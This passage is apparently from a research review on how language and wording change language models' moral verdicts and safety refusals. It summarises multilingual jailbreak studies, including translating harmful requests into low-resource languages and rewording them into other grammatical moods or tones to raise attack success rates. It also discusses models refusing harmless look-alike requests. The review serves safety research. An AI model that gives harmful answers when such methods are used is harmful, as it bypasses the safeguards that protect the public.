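However, the last two rows show that changing the story language altered at least as many single verdicts as changing the reasoning language, though its changes largely cancelled out. By contrast, in an analysis of eight of the models, reasoning in Chinese changed about 19 of every 100 verdicts on the Reddit stories, making 13 more lenient and 6 harsher, a net shift of 7. Difficulty in reading might well cause scattered errors in both directions, and changing the story language produced something like that pattern. So the study is evidence against reading difficulty as a cause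 of leniency, but not as a cause of inconsistency.

It is also a mild test of difficulty, because Chinese is not a rare language for these models, several of which come from Chinese companies. A language that a model reads badly might give a different result. Difficulty can also affect writing. The written reasoning was about a quarter as long in Chinese, counted in characters. A Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter, but Li and colleagues accept that the models may have deliberated less.

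The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Three models often did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among the six that nearly always did, changing the reasoning language shifted judgments by 5.2 points, and changing the story language shifted them by 3.5. For the Reddit stories, calculating from the rates listed for each model gives larger shifts than the headline figures, roughly 11 and 7 points, with the reasoning language still having the larger effect.

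### Weaker judgment, other norms or instability

Some of the explanations that models wrote for Li and colleagues do point to different norms. In one story, the administrator of a discussion site deleted every thread about a controversial public figure. A model condemned this as censorship when everything was in English, but excused it when everything was in Chinese, citing the emphasis in China on keeping online spaces clean. The researchers picked this case because the verdict had changed sharply, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

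The researchers may have encouraged such answers by telling the model to reason as a native speaker of the language in question. In a small follow-up on 30 stories, they asked three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. The number of changed verdicts fell by 12% to 33%. These percentages mean little with so few stories, and Claude's reduction was about one story.

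If models took on the norms of each language community, they should agree with native speakers about equally well in every language. Farid and colleagues' results do not fit this pattern, even allowing for the doubtful Hindi scores. In Arabic, average agreement was 0.47. Native speakers' moral values also did little to predict the models' choices. Concern for others' welfare, for instance, predicted choices in none of the six languages. The models may sometimes apply stereotypes of a culture, but there is little sign that they track what its members think.

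Instability probably explains much of the change in verdicts between languages. Rewording changed about 19% of answers in Jin and colleagues' study, and changing the story language changed 16% to 18% of verdicts in Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues ran each condition once and did not measure how often rewording a story would change the verdict, so the rewording figure has to come from a study with different models and tasks, which makes the comparison rough. They repeated part of the work with Google Translate instead of a language model as the translator. The gap in leniency between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

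Models' moral judgments can also be unstable within a single language. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding morally irrelevant material to English test questions changed models' judgments. The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller models tested, so stronger models may be more stable.

These studies give the least support to the claim that judgment weakens. Li and colleagues found that models ranked moral considerations in much the same order in all four conditions (an average rank correlation of 0.88) and differed mainly in how harshly they judged. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shifted threshold than lost discrimination. A more lenient model is not necessarily a worse judge, especially of Reddit stories that people disagree about.

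### A foreign-language effect in models

Li and colleagues compare their result with the finding that bilingual people judge more leniently in a foreign language. The comparison is loose because the models judged everyday wrongs, for which the human effect is probably close to zero.

The direction of the results is also a problem for the idea that a foreign language affects models as it affects people. Ernie, made by the Chinese company Baidu, showed the largest shift towards leniency in Chinese. On the Reddit stories, it condemned 55% of narrators when everything was in English and 31% when everything was in Chinese. Unless Ernie learned mainly from English text, this is the reverse of the human pattern, in which people are more lenient in a foreign language.

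The other studies offer no better support. Farid and colleagues classified Qwen3.5-27B's explanations and found that utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was. An effect like the human one would have made the model more utilitarian in a language it knew less well. Jin and colleagues used dilemmas that are closer to the switch dilemma than to the footbridge dilemma, since the car must hit somebody either way. People hardly change their choices in the switch dilemma when they read it in a foreign language.

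Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models show a foreign-language effect, and their study has the closest thing to a comprehension test. They gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 four dilemmas in seven languages. In one dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug. Each model first gave its own verdict, and then had to resolve the dilemma according to a stated policy, such as putting loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality. The same researchers had earlier scored models with the Defining Issues Test, a psychological questionnaire about moral dilemmas.

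To follow a policy, a model has to understand the story and the policy and work out what the policy implies, but it needs little moral judgment of its own. The policies came in opposed pairs, so a model that ignored them and always gave the same verdict would be right half the time.

| Policies followed correctly | English | Spanish | Russian | Arabic | Chinese | Swahili | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
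| GPT-4 | 93% | 88% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 72% | 63% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 63% | 70% | 47% | 61% | 41% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 59% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 53% | 50% | 52% |

GPT-4 scored 30 points lower in Hindi than in English, a drop of more than two thirds of the distance between its English score and 50%. ChatGPT scored so close to 50% in English that it could drop only slightly before reaching that level.

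The researchers measured two kinds of failure, which they call bias and confusion. Bias is the share of cases in which a model kept its own verdict although the policy required the opposite, and confusion is the share in which it abandoned its own verdict although the policy supported it. The researchers suggest that high confusion may mean the model has not understood the dilemma. GPT-4 scored lowest on both measures, and Llama 2 was the most confused.

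GPT-4's verdicts also changed with the language. On one dilemma, its usual answer in most other languages was the opposite of its English one. In English, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, its answers never varied within each language, so the difference looks settled in at least some languages. In Hindi, Russian and Swahili, its most common answer came up only 57% to 67% of the time. On the drug dilemma in Hindi, that figure was only half, even though the researchers changed only the order of the options.

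Agarwal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the differences reflect culture or poor performance. For Hindi, poor performance seems enough to explain them. A model that so often fails to apply a rule it has just read will give different moral verdicts whether or not its moral judgment has changed. Spanish would be better for detecting a change in moral judgment, since GPT-4 followed policies almost as well in Spanish as in English, but four dilemmas are far too few to find one.

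These models date from 2023, and current ones read Hindi and Swahili much better, so a fair test is now easier to run. Researchers would give a model the same sacrificial dilemmas in each language, reword each one several times to measure how much its answers change with the wording, and add factual questions about who would die and why.

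## Harmful requests in languages with little training data

In 2023, GPT-4 refused 99% of a set of harmful requests in English but only 17% of the same requests in Zulu. None of the human experiments found a change that large. But GPT-4 also understood Zulu less well than English, and the early studies of low-resource languages counted harmful answers without measuring understanding separately. Later work provides some of these measurements.

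### The 2023 findings

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages and gave them to GPT-4. They translated the replies back into English and labelled each one as harmful, a refusal or unclear, which meant it was nonsense or missed the point of the request. The table shows results for English and six of the 12 languages.

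| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

The paper's best-known figure is a 79% attack success rate, which is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages (Scots Gaelic, Zulu, Hmong and Guarani). Each request therefore had four attempts. The average success rate for a single language is 35%.

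In Hmong and Guarani, refusals nearly disappeared, but two thirds of the replies were unclear. GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English, so its understanding had evidently fallen sharply along with its refusals. Scots Gaelic better fits the hypothesis that moral judgment weakens more than understanding, since refusals fell by 54 percentage points while only 12% of replies were unclear. A harmful answer that stays on topic is some evidence that the model understood the request, but only weak evidence of how well. Yong and colleagues noticed that the answers were less detailed than those from a well-known English jailbreak.

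They attribute the result to mismatched generalisation, the hypothesis that a model's skills extend to input that its safety training did not cover. They did not test harmless requests, so it is impossible to tell from the figures whether the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or changed how readily they refuse requests in general.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful, averaged over three languages in each group.

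| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

These rates are much lower than the rate for Zulu, partly because the low-resource languages here (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) are less obscure. Yong and colleagues classed Bengali as medium-resource. The two studies found similar rates of harmful answers from GPT-4 in Bengali, 13.3% and 12.7%, although they used different requests and translators.

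Deng and colleagues also trained ChatGPT further on 500 examples, 50 in each of the ten languages. About a third of the examples showed how to handle an unsafe request. ChatGPT's average rate of harmful answers outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it much Swahili, which suggests that part of the original gap came from missing safety training rather than poor comprehension. But training on more safety examples lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, and Deng and colleagues did not check whether it had begun to refuse harmless requests.

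### Separating the language from the model and the request

The rate of harmful answers depends on how safe the model is, how difficult the requests are and how the language affects the model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these factors with item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate how able students are and how difficult questions are from the same set of answers.

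They gave the MultiJail requests to 16 models from five companies. They ran most of the models at four settings of randomness, which makes 61 configurations, and collected ten replies to every request in each of ten languages, about 1.9 million in total. GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply was safe. The formula for the probability of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative numbers approach 0%.

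| Term | Meaning | Depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ | The model's general safety | Model |
| δ | How much safer or less safe the model is in one language | Model and language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
| γ | The general difficulty of the language | Language |
| τ | The extra difficulty of one request in one language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

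In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If α has its average value of 2.72 and the model's safety exceeds the hardness of the request by 1, the probability of a safe reply in English is 94%. This probability falls to 80% in a language with a γ of 0.5, and to 50% if the request also has a τ of 0.5 in that language.

The data alone cannot fully separate a language's overall difficulty (γ) from the extra difficulty of particular requests in that language (τ), because the results look the same whether the language is hard or all the requests happen to be hard in it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that most values of τ are close to zero and used 40 requests that seemed to behave alike in every language as a fixed reference. In simulations, this worked well when some requests became harder and others easier. When half of the requests became harder and none became easier, 60% of the reference requests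 were unsuitable, which is worse than picking at random. When half were affected, with a mix of harder and easier requests like that in the real data, 27% were unsuitable.

The researchers call γ "global language processing difficulty", but they estimated it only from judgments of safety. A group of models that read Swahili perfectly but never learned to refuse harmful requests in it would produce the same γ as a group that could barely read it. So although the formula separates the effects of a whole language from those of particular requests, it does not separate poor comprehension from weak safety training.

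Across all the models, language was a weak predictor of whether a reply would be safe. Zhang and colleagues tested how well different facts predict safety, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language alone scored 0.53, while the model alone scored 0.70. One reason is that a language in which one model is less safe can be one in which another is safer.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest rate of harmful answers. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. If difficulty processing a language weakened refusal in general, this order should have been reversed, as it often was for the GPT models.

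The count of 22 configurations overstates how widespread the pattern is, because several configurations of one model are not independent cases. If each model is counted once, English was the weakest language for 6 of 16. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so its weakest language may not be much worse than the others. The models showing the pattern also changed when Zhang and colleagues used a different set of requests. English was again the weakest language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations showed the pattern for the first time and eight fewer Grok configurations did. Whether a model is least safe in English seems to depend on the requests as well as the model.

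Grok may have given fewer harmful answers in other languages only because it did not understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues had another model search Grok's replies for signs of misunderstanding, such as asking for a translation or answering off topic. It flagged 4.0% of the replies in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali, or 2.2% across the three. It also flagged 0.6% in English, which Grok can read, so some of the flags must be false alarms. Removing the flagged replies raises the rate of harmful answers in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the English rate.

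A complete failure to understand the requests therefore explains very little of Grok's pattern. Partial understanding could explain more, because the audit counted any engagement with the content as understanding. A model that understands only the topic of a Javanese request might have good reason to refuse it, but it would need the details to give useful help.

Answers were also less consistent in low-resource languages, where more requests got a safe reply on some of the ten tries and an unsafe one on others. English had the fewest such requests. A difficulty account predicts this, since a model that only partly understands a request may interpret it differently from one try to the next. However, safer models tended to be less consistent (a correlation of 0.59), so inconsistency is not simply a sign of a weak model.

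The audit of MultiJail raises doubts about all the studies that use it. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems in 11% of the translations they checked. In Bengali, for example, a question about stealing a car had become one about warming it up. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but errors like this one seem to have caused some of its most extreme values. GPT-5.2 also rated 14% of the English originals as harmless or mostly harmless. A model arguably should not refuse those, so one that answers more of them in Swahili than in English is not obviously less safe in Swahili.

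### When a harder language means fewer harmful answers

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. With plain requests, only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). Language had no significant effect on how often answers were harmful, though it affected how often they were nonsense or irrelevant. The test used only 47 requests, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

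Marx and Dunaiski contrast these low rates with a figure of 83% for Swahili, which they attribute to Deng and colleagues, and conclude that simple translation has become much less effective. But 83% cannot be the 2023 rate for plain requests. ChatGPT averaged 14.9% across the three low-resource languages, including 28.3% for Bengali, so its Swahili rate was at most 16.5%. The 83% figure must come from a condition in which Deng and colleagues added a known jailbreak to each request. Models may well have improved since 2023, but this comparison greatly exaggerates the change.

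Longer conversations designed to wear down a model's refusals gave different results. Marx and Dunaiski first used machine-translated conversations from an existing set, then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves.

| Language | Harmful, machine translation | Harmful, native speakers | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 73% | 88% | +15 |
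| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% | +20 |
| Swahili | 62% | 63% | +1 |
| Zulu | 49% | 62% | +13 |
| Xhosa | 46% | 58% | +12 |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had been limiting the attacks, but the English results make this doubtful. English needed no translation, yet the rate rose by 15 points, presumably because people could adapt to what the model had just written. The rate rose more only in Afrikaans. The models produced more irrelevant replies and gibberish in Xhosa and Zulu, so poor understanding probably did reduce the harmful answers there. The experiment cannot show whether the problem was the translations or the models' own command of the languages.

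Here the harder languages produced fewer harmful answers than English, whereas in 2023 they produced more. Both results could occur if a harder language weakens both a model's refusals and its ability to help. When a model refuses nearly every harmful request in English, a harder language can only make it look less safe, because it may refuse less often. Once an attack has overcome most of the model's refusals in English, a harder language mainly reduces its ability to give a harmful answer, which makes it look safer.

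*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, by Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), tested six models in ten languages, with plain requests and with two published jailbreak methods. Whether the models were safer in English or in Telugu, a low-resource language, depended on the type of request. Ranked across the models, English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe under one of the jailbreaks. Telugu was the third least safe for plain requests and the safest under both jailbreaks. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests in English and 36% in Telugu. With one of the jailbreaks, the rates were 99.5% in English and 71% in Telugu.

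Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at interpreting jailbreaks in languages they handle well. Deng and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they translated the added jailbreak into each language instead of leaving it in English. ChatGPT's average rate of harmful answers fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest drops in the low-resource languages. Difficult input evidently interferes with both following and refusing harmful instructions, so a rate of harmful answers shows only which effect was larger in that test.

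### Exam scores for the same models

Atil and colleagues also report each model's accuracy on a translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, so safety can be compared directly with task competence. The table compares English with Bengali. The harmful-answer rates are for 200 requests, and the last column shows results with the jailbreak that was most effective overall.

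| Model | Exam accuracy | Harmful, plain requests | Harmful, with jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87% to 76% | 4% to 8% | 15% to 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% to 79% | 6% to 1.5% | 0% to 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% to 63% | 13.5% to 38% | 47.5% to 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% to 40% | 6% to 54% | 94.5% to 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79% to 54% | 2% to 15.5% | 99.5% to 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% to 45% | 11.5% to 44.5% | 99% to 85.5% |

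With plain requests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 11 or 12 points of exam accuracy in Bengali but gave few harmful answers in either language, which counts against the weakening hypothesis. The Llama and Qwen models became both less accurate and less safe. Llama 70B lost similar amounts of each, 18 points of accuracy and 24.5 points of safety. Llama 8B lost nearly twice as many points of safety as of accuracy (48 against 26), but its accuracy had much less room to fall because guessing would score 25% on the exam. Across models and languages, lower accuracy went with more harmful answers (a rank correlation of −0.70), as it would if the same difficulty reduced both accuracy and safety.

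The jailbreak column gives the hypothesis its best support. GPT-4o's harmful answers rose by 67 points while its accuracy fell by 11. Claude Sonnet 4's results in Chinese are even clearer. Its accuracy was 86%, only 5 points below its English score, but with the same jailbreak, the share of its answers that were harmful rose from zero in English to 45% in Chinese. Its safety fell more than its competence whether the change is measured in points, shares, failures or odds. Atil and colleagues observed that in English, Claude usually recognised the attempt to trick it and refused. It seems to have recognised the attempt less often in Chinese, although it can read Chinese well.

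But that gap in safety behaviour appeared with rather little processing difficulty. If difficulty were the cause, Claude should have done worse in Bengali than in Chinese, but it did much better in Bengali, with 13% harmful answers. Uneven safety training would explain this more easily. The harmful-answer rates leave out garbled replies.

These models are no longer current, and the developers' own system cards may contain paired scores for their successors.

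Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, added harmless requests as a control. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 79% in seven medium-resource ones and 44% in six low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, they refused an average of 10% of harmless requests.

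Those averages give a d′ of about 1.1 in the low-resource languages. It would have been that low in the high-resource languages only if the models had refused about half of the harmless requests there, and they refused far fewer. So the models' refusals separated harmful requests from harmless ones less well in the low-resource languages, which greater permissiveness alone would not explain. The table shows how much this varied, with d′ calculated from the refusal rates. The exam is another translated version of MMLU.

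| Model and language | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | Exam accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, Swahili | 86% | 1% | 3.4 | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Yoruba | 67% | 30% | 0.9 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 39% | 1% | 2.1 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba | 21% | 10% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili | 23% | 9% | 0.6 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Yoruba | 44% | 40% | 0.1 | 28% |

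Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba at almost the same rate, so its refusal rate for harmful requests, nearly twice as high in Yoruba as in Swahili, doesn't show that it is safer in Yoruba. A model can evidently refuse many more harmless requests in a language it reads badly.

Exam accuracy is near the 25% expected from guessing in every row, yet d′ ranges from 0.1 to 3.4. Gemma's refusals in Swahili were highly accurate, although its exam answers were little better than guesses. This is more likely because the exam was too hard to measure the relevant understanding than because understanding weakened more than moral judgment, which would be the opposite of the hypothesis. A model can recognise a dangerous request in Swahili without being able to answer a university physics question in it. Aziz and colleagues argue from the models' internal activity that the models often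 still detect harm in requests they fail to refuse.

The harmless requests, though, may have been too easy, since Gemma refused only 1% of them in Swahili. *How I Aligned Your Model*, a 2026 paper on multilingual safety training, used a stricter control by measuring over-refusal in each language on harmless requests that closely match harmful ones.

### Comprehension of the requests themselves

Asking a model what a harmful request means measures its understanding better than an exam does. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked ten models to summarise, in English, the aim of requests written in seven languages. Four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, correctly summarised 99% of the English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in the four low-resource languages (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian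 Creole). The larger open models and the commercial ones correctly summarised 60% to 95% in those languages.

In the main experiment, the models could look up a web page before answering one of 296 harmful requests. The page was always in English. Nawal and colleagues recorded how often each model looked up the page and how often its answer was then harmful. The commercial models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1.

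| | English | Chinese and Hindi | Low-resource languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small open models, page looked up | 62% | 76% | 92% |
| Small open models, answer harmful | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Commercial models, page looked up | 39% | 44% | 71% |
| Commercial models, answer harmful | 47% | 67% | 61% |

The small models' answers became less harmful in the languages they understood worst, but more of them failed to address the task. In an automated audit, these failures rose from 8% to 22% of answers, while refusals stayed at about 25%. Measuring only harmfulness would therefore make these models look safer in Lao than in English.

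Nawal and colleagues then split the requests, excluding those about copyright, by whether the model had understood them. When the small models understood a request in a low-resource language, the share of harmful answers was 68% in English and 71% in that language. When they did not, the share was 64% in English and 54% in that language. This is close to a fair test because it measures comprehension and safety on the same requests, and it shows almost no extra loss of safety when the models understood the request. However, these models gave so many harmful answers in English that they had little safety left to lose. The split also covers only their final answers, and they had already become much more willing to look up pages for harmful requests.

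The commercial models are a better test because they refused more in English and lost less of their comprehension. Their answers became more harmful in both groups of languages. The increase remained when Nawal and colleagues compared only requests for which a model had looked up the page in both languages, so a change in the mix of requests does not explain it.

The commercial models looked up a page for about 95% of the harmless control requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo. If we count not looking up a page as a refusal, d′, which measures how well the models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, fell by nearly half, from about 2.0 to 1.1. The increase was therefore not just a general tendency to look up more pages.

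Misunderstanding could explain much of this loss. As a group, the commercial models understood at least 60% of the requests in each low-resource language. If they misunderstood 40% of the Igbo requests, treated those like harmless ones and otherwise behaved as they did in English, they would have looked up about 62% of the pages for harmful requests. Poor comprehension would then account for at most two thirds of the rise from 39% to 73%, and the rest would be a real loss. This estimate assumes that the models misunderstood requests at random. If they mainly misunderstood requests that they would have refused in English, misunderstanding could account for the whole rise.

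Machine translation may account for some of the effect. Across all ten models, the rate of looking up pages for harmful requests rose by 27.5 points in Igbo, but by 23.3 points when Nawal and colleagues kept only the translations that passed their strictest check. No native speakers of the four low-resource languages checked the translations or the judgments of harm.

Two further experiments separated reading from writing. When Nawal and colleagues made only the reading harder, by translating the web page and leaving the request in English, the commercial models' answers did not become more harmful (the average changed by −3 points). When they kept the translated page but told the models to answer in its language instead of in English, harmful answers rose from 50% to 57%. The request and page were the same in both conditions, so difficulty in reading cannot explain the rise. The rise was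 12 points in Chinese and Hindi but only about 1 point in Igbo and Swahili. If difficulty were the cause, the rise should have been larger in the languages the models know less well. Li and colleagues had similarly found that the language a model reasoned in shifted its overall harshness more than the language of the story did.

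## Readable English requests in unfamiliar wording

A model that answers a harmful request in Zulu may have misread it. Misreading is much less likely when the request is in plain English and only its grammar, tone or style has changed, because such rewording makes a request less familiar but usually not much harder to process. If the rewording sharply lowers the refusal rate, the cause is probably something other than processing difficulty.

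### The same request in eight sentence forms

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) started with 100 harmful requests phrased as commands. A language model rewrote each one in seven other grammatical forms, including questions and statements. They then sent all eight versions to 16 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In every model, the attack success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the most effective form than for the command.

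These increases look larger than the effect of rewording a request once because the researchers collected ten answers to each version and counted the version as a success if any answer was harmful. With ten attempts, a rise from 1% to 5% per answer becomes a rise from about 10% to 40%. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model they studied in more detail, the increase was 60 percentage points with ten attempts and 24 with one.

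The other choice was to report the worst of the seven rewordings. The same form was worst in all 16 models, so chance cannot explain much of why it came out highest, but it is still a poor guide to rewording in general. With a single attempt, Gemma 2 2B gave harmful answers to 24% of requests in the worst form and 2% in the mildest.

The researchers also reworded 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table shows Gemma's refusals with one attempt.

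| Wording | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | 100% | 25% |
| Average of the seven rewordings | 86% | 15% |
| Worst form | 76% | 8% |

Rewording usually made this model refuse fewer harmless requests too, so part of the change is a shifted threshold. But the model also seems to have become somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The test had only 100 requests, so the true refusal rate for commands could be as low as 97%. Even from that starting point, a model whose threshold had shifted just enough for it to refuse 8% of the harmless requests should still have refused about 87% of the harmful ones.

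Klerings and colleagues then strengthened a feature of Gemma's internal activity associated with commands. This made the model refuse every reworded harmful request it had previously answered, but also about half to two thirds of the harmless look-alikes. Strengthening random features turned only 18% of the harmful answers into refusals. The command form evidently pushes this model towards refusal, at least when the content looks suspicious.

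The researchers trace the weakness to post-training data, in which commands are by far the most common form. To test this, they trained three versions of the same base model. The figures are attack success rates within ten attempts.

| Safety examples in training | Commands | Worst form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38% | 90% |
| Commands only | 0% | 85% |
| All eight forms | 23% | 8% |

The last column of the table gives the rate for the one form that was worst under the first two kinds of training. Varied safety examples almost removed the problem in that form, although the requests were no easier to read. This is good evidence for mismatched generalisation. But the first row shows that the two forms differed by 52 points without any safety examples, so narrow safety training cannot have created the whole gap.

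The retrained models did about equally well on four standard ability tests, but those tests used ordinary wording, and Klerings and colleagues did not measure task competence on the rewordings. They found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about 70% of the time in every form. This suggests that the models could still recognize harm, though 70% is not very accurate when guessing would give 50%.

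### Changes in both directions

The results of a second study are less alarming. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in its original English and in four other versions. These were an English paraphrase, an indirect question in English, a Chinese version, and a version that mixed English and Chinese. Each model answered each version once.

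On average, the models gave harmful answers to 12.4% of the original requests, 11.1% of the paraphrases and 7.9% of the indirect questions. Refusals also fell slightly, from 82% to 81% for paraphrases and 78% for indirect questions, so a few more replies were neither refusals nor harmful. In 20 comparisons of a model's answers to the original requests with its answers to one type of rewording, the rate of harmful answers changed significantly in six. Five of those changes were decreases, and the only increase was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese.

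These averages don't show how often a model's response to an individual request changed with the wording. The second column of the table gives the share of harmful requests that a model handled safely in the original wording but answered harmfully in at least one other form. The third column gives the share of 250 harmless requests from the XSTest over-refusal test that the model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other form.

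| Model | New harmful answers | New refusals of harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2% | 18.0% |

Random variation does not explain the new harmful answers. When the researchers repeated the original requests five times with two of the models, none of the safety verdicts changed.

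The column of new harmful answers counts only changes for the worse and gives each request four chances to change, so it can suggest that rewording erodes safety even if harmful answers become less common. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to 18.9% of the original requests but 6.8% of the indirect questions, so at least 12% of the requests changed from a harmful answer to a safe one. That is about twice the share that changed from safe to harmful in at least one of the four forms.

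Each rewording may slightly raise a model's estimate of harm for some requests and slightly lower it for others. Requests near the threshold for refusal would then cross it in both directions, and the average rate of harmful answers would hardly change. This fits the results better than two other explanations. If rewording only made models more permissive, they should not have begun to refuse harmless requests. If it made them worse at recognising harm, they might well have refused more harmless requests, but their average rate of harmful answers should also have risen.

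However, the two sets of requests were not matched. They covered different topics and may have differed in how close they were to the threshold, so the similar percentages could be a coincidence. XSTest can also hardly show a fall in refusals. The look-alikes in *Mood Matters* were a closer match, and most rewordings there reduced refusals of harmless requests. Rewording may mainly make some models less consistent and others more permissive.

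Rewording a request can also change its meaning. A judging model rated the harmful aim as intact in 92% of the paraphrases but only 82% of the indirect questions, so some of the drop in harmful answers to indirect questions came from milder requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that earlier studies reported larger effects partly because they did not check for such changes. In their own data, leaving out rewordings that had changed the aim made little difference. The share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one form fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and stayed the same for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.

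In an earlier talk about research at Google DeepMind, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli reported that GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from zero to over 90% with natural-sounding questions close in meaning to the originals. The method did not keep the request the same, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone.

Zhou and colleagues did not test competence on the reworded material, so their study cannot show whether answers to ordinary questions would have been equally unstable.

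### Eleven tones of voice

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote 512 harmful requests in eleven tones, such as polite, sad or threatening, and tested them on 16 models. The attack success rate rose most in a small Llama model, from 7% to 64.5% on one set of requests.

That figure is far higher than the rates for single tones, so it appears to count a request as a success if any of the eleven tones produced a harmful answer. The table shows averages calculated from the published rates for each of the three sets of requests.

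| Request set | Original wording | Any of eleven tones | One tone, on average | After neutralising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 10% | 36% | 7% | 11% |
| MultiJail | 5% | 29% | 5% | 8% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 49% | 11% | 6% |

If the single-tone rates cover the same models and requests, the models were no less safe on average across the tones than with the original wording. On HarmBench, three tones raised the rate to between 12% and 14%, and the other eight lowered it to between 2% and 10%. These changes again look more like movement in both directions than a general loss of safety, although a persistent user could still exploit them by trying several tones.

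For the last column, a second model, GPT-4.1, restated each request in a neutral style before the tested model saw it. On HarmBench and MultiJail, this returned the rates to near those for the original wording. Panda and Rai take the drop as evidence that tone had caused the increase. The JailbreakHub result casts doubt on this, because the neutralised requests succeeded far less often than the originals, which had no added tone. JailbreakHub consists of jailbreaks collected from real use, so GPT-4.1 probably removed parts of them along with the tone. It may also have softened some requests in the other sets.

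The study included neither harmless requests nor a measure of competence in the eleven tones.

### Familiar phrases

Common wording can also weaken refusals. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, took 2,134 harmful requests from seven standard tests and removed phrases that only specify the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 gave more harmful answers when the phrase was present. If unfamiliarity were what weakens refusals, these common phrases should have made the answers safer.

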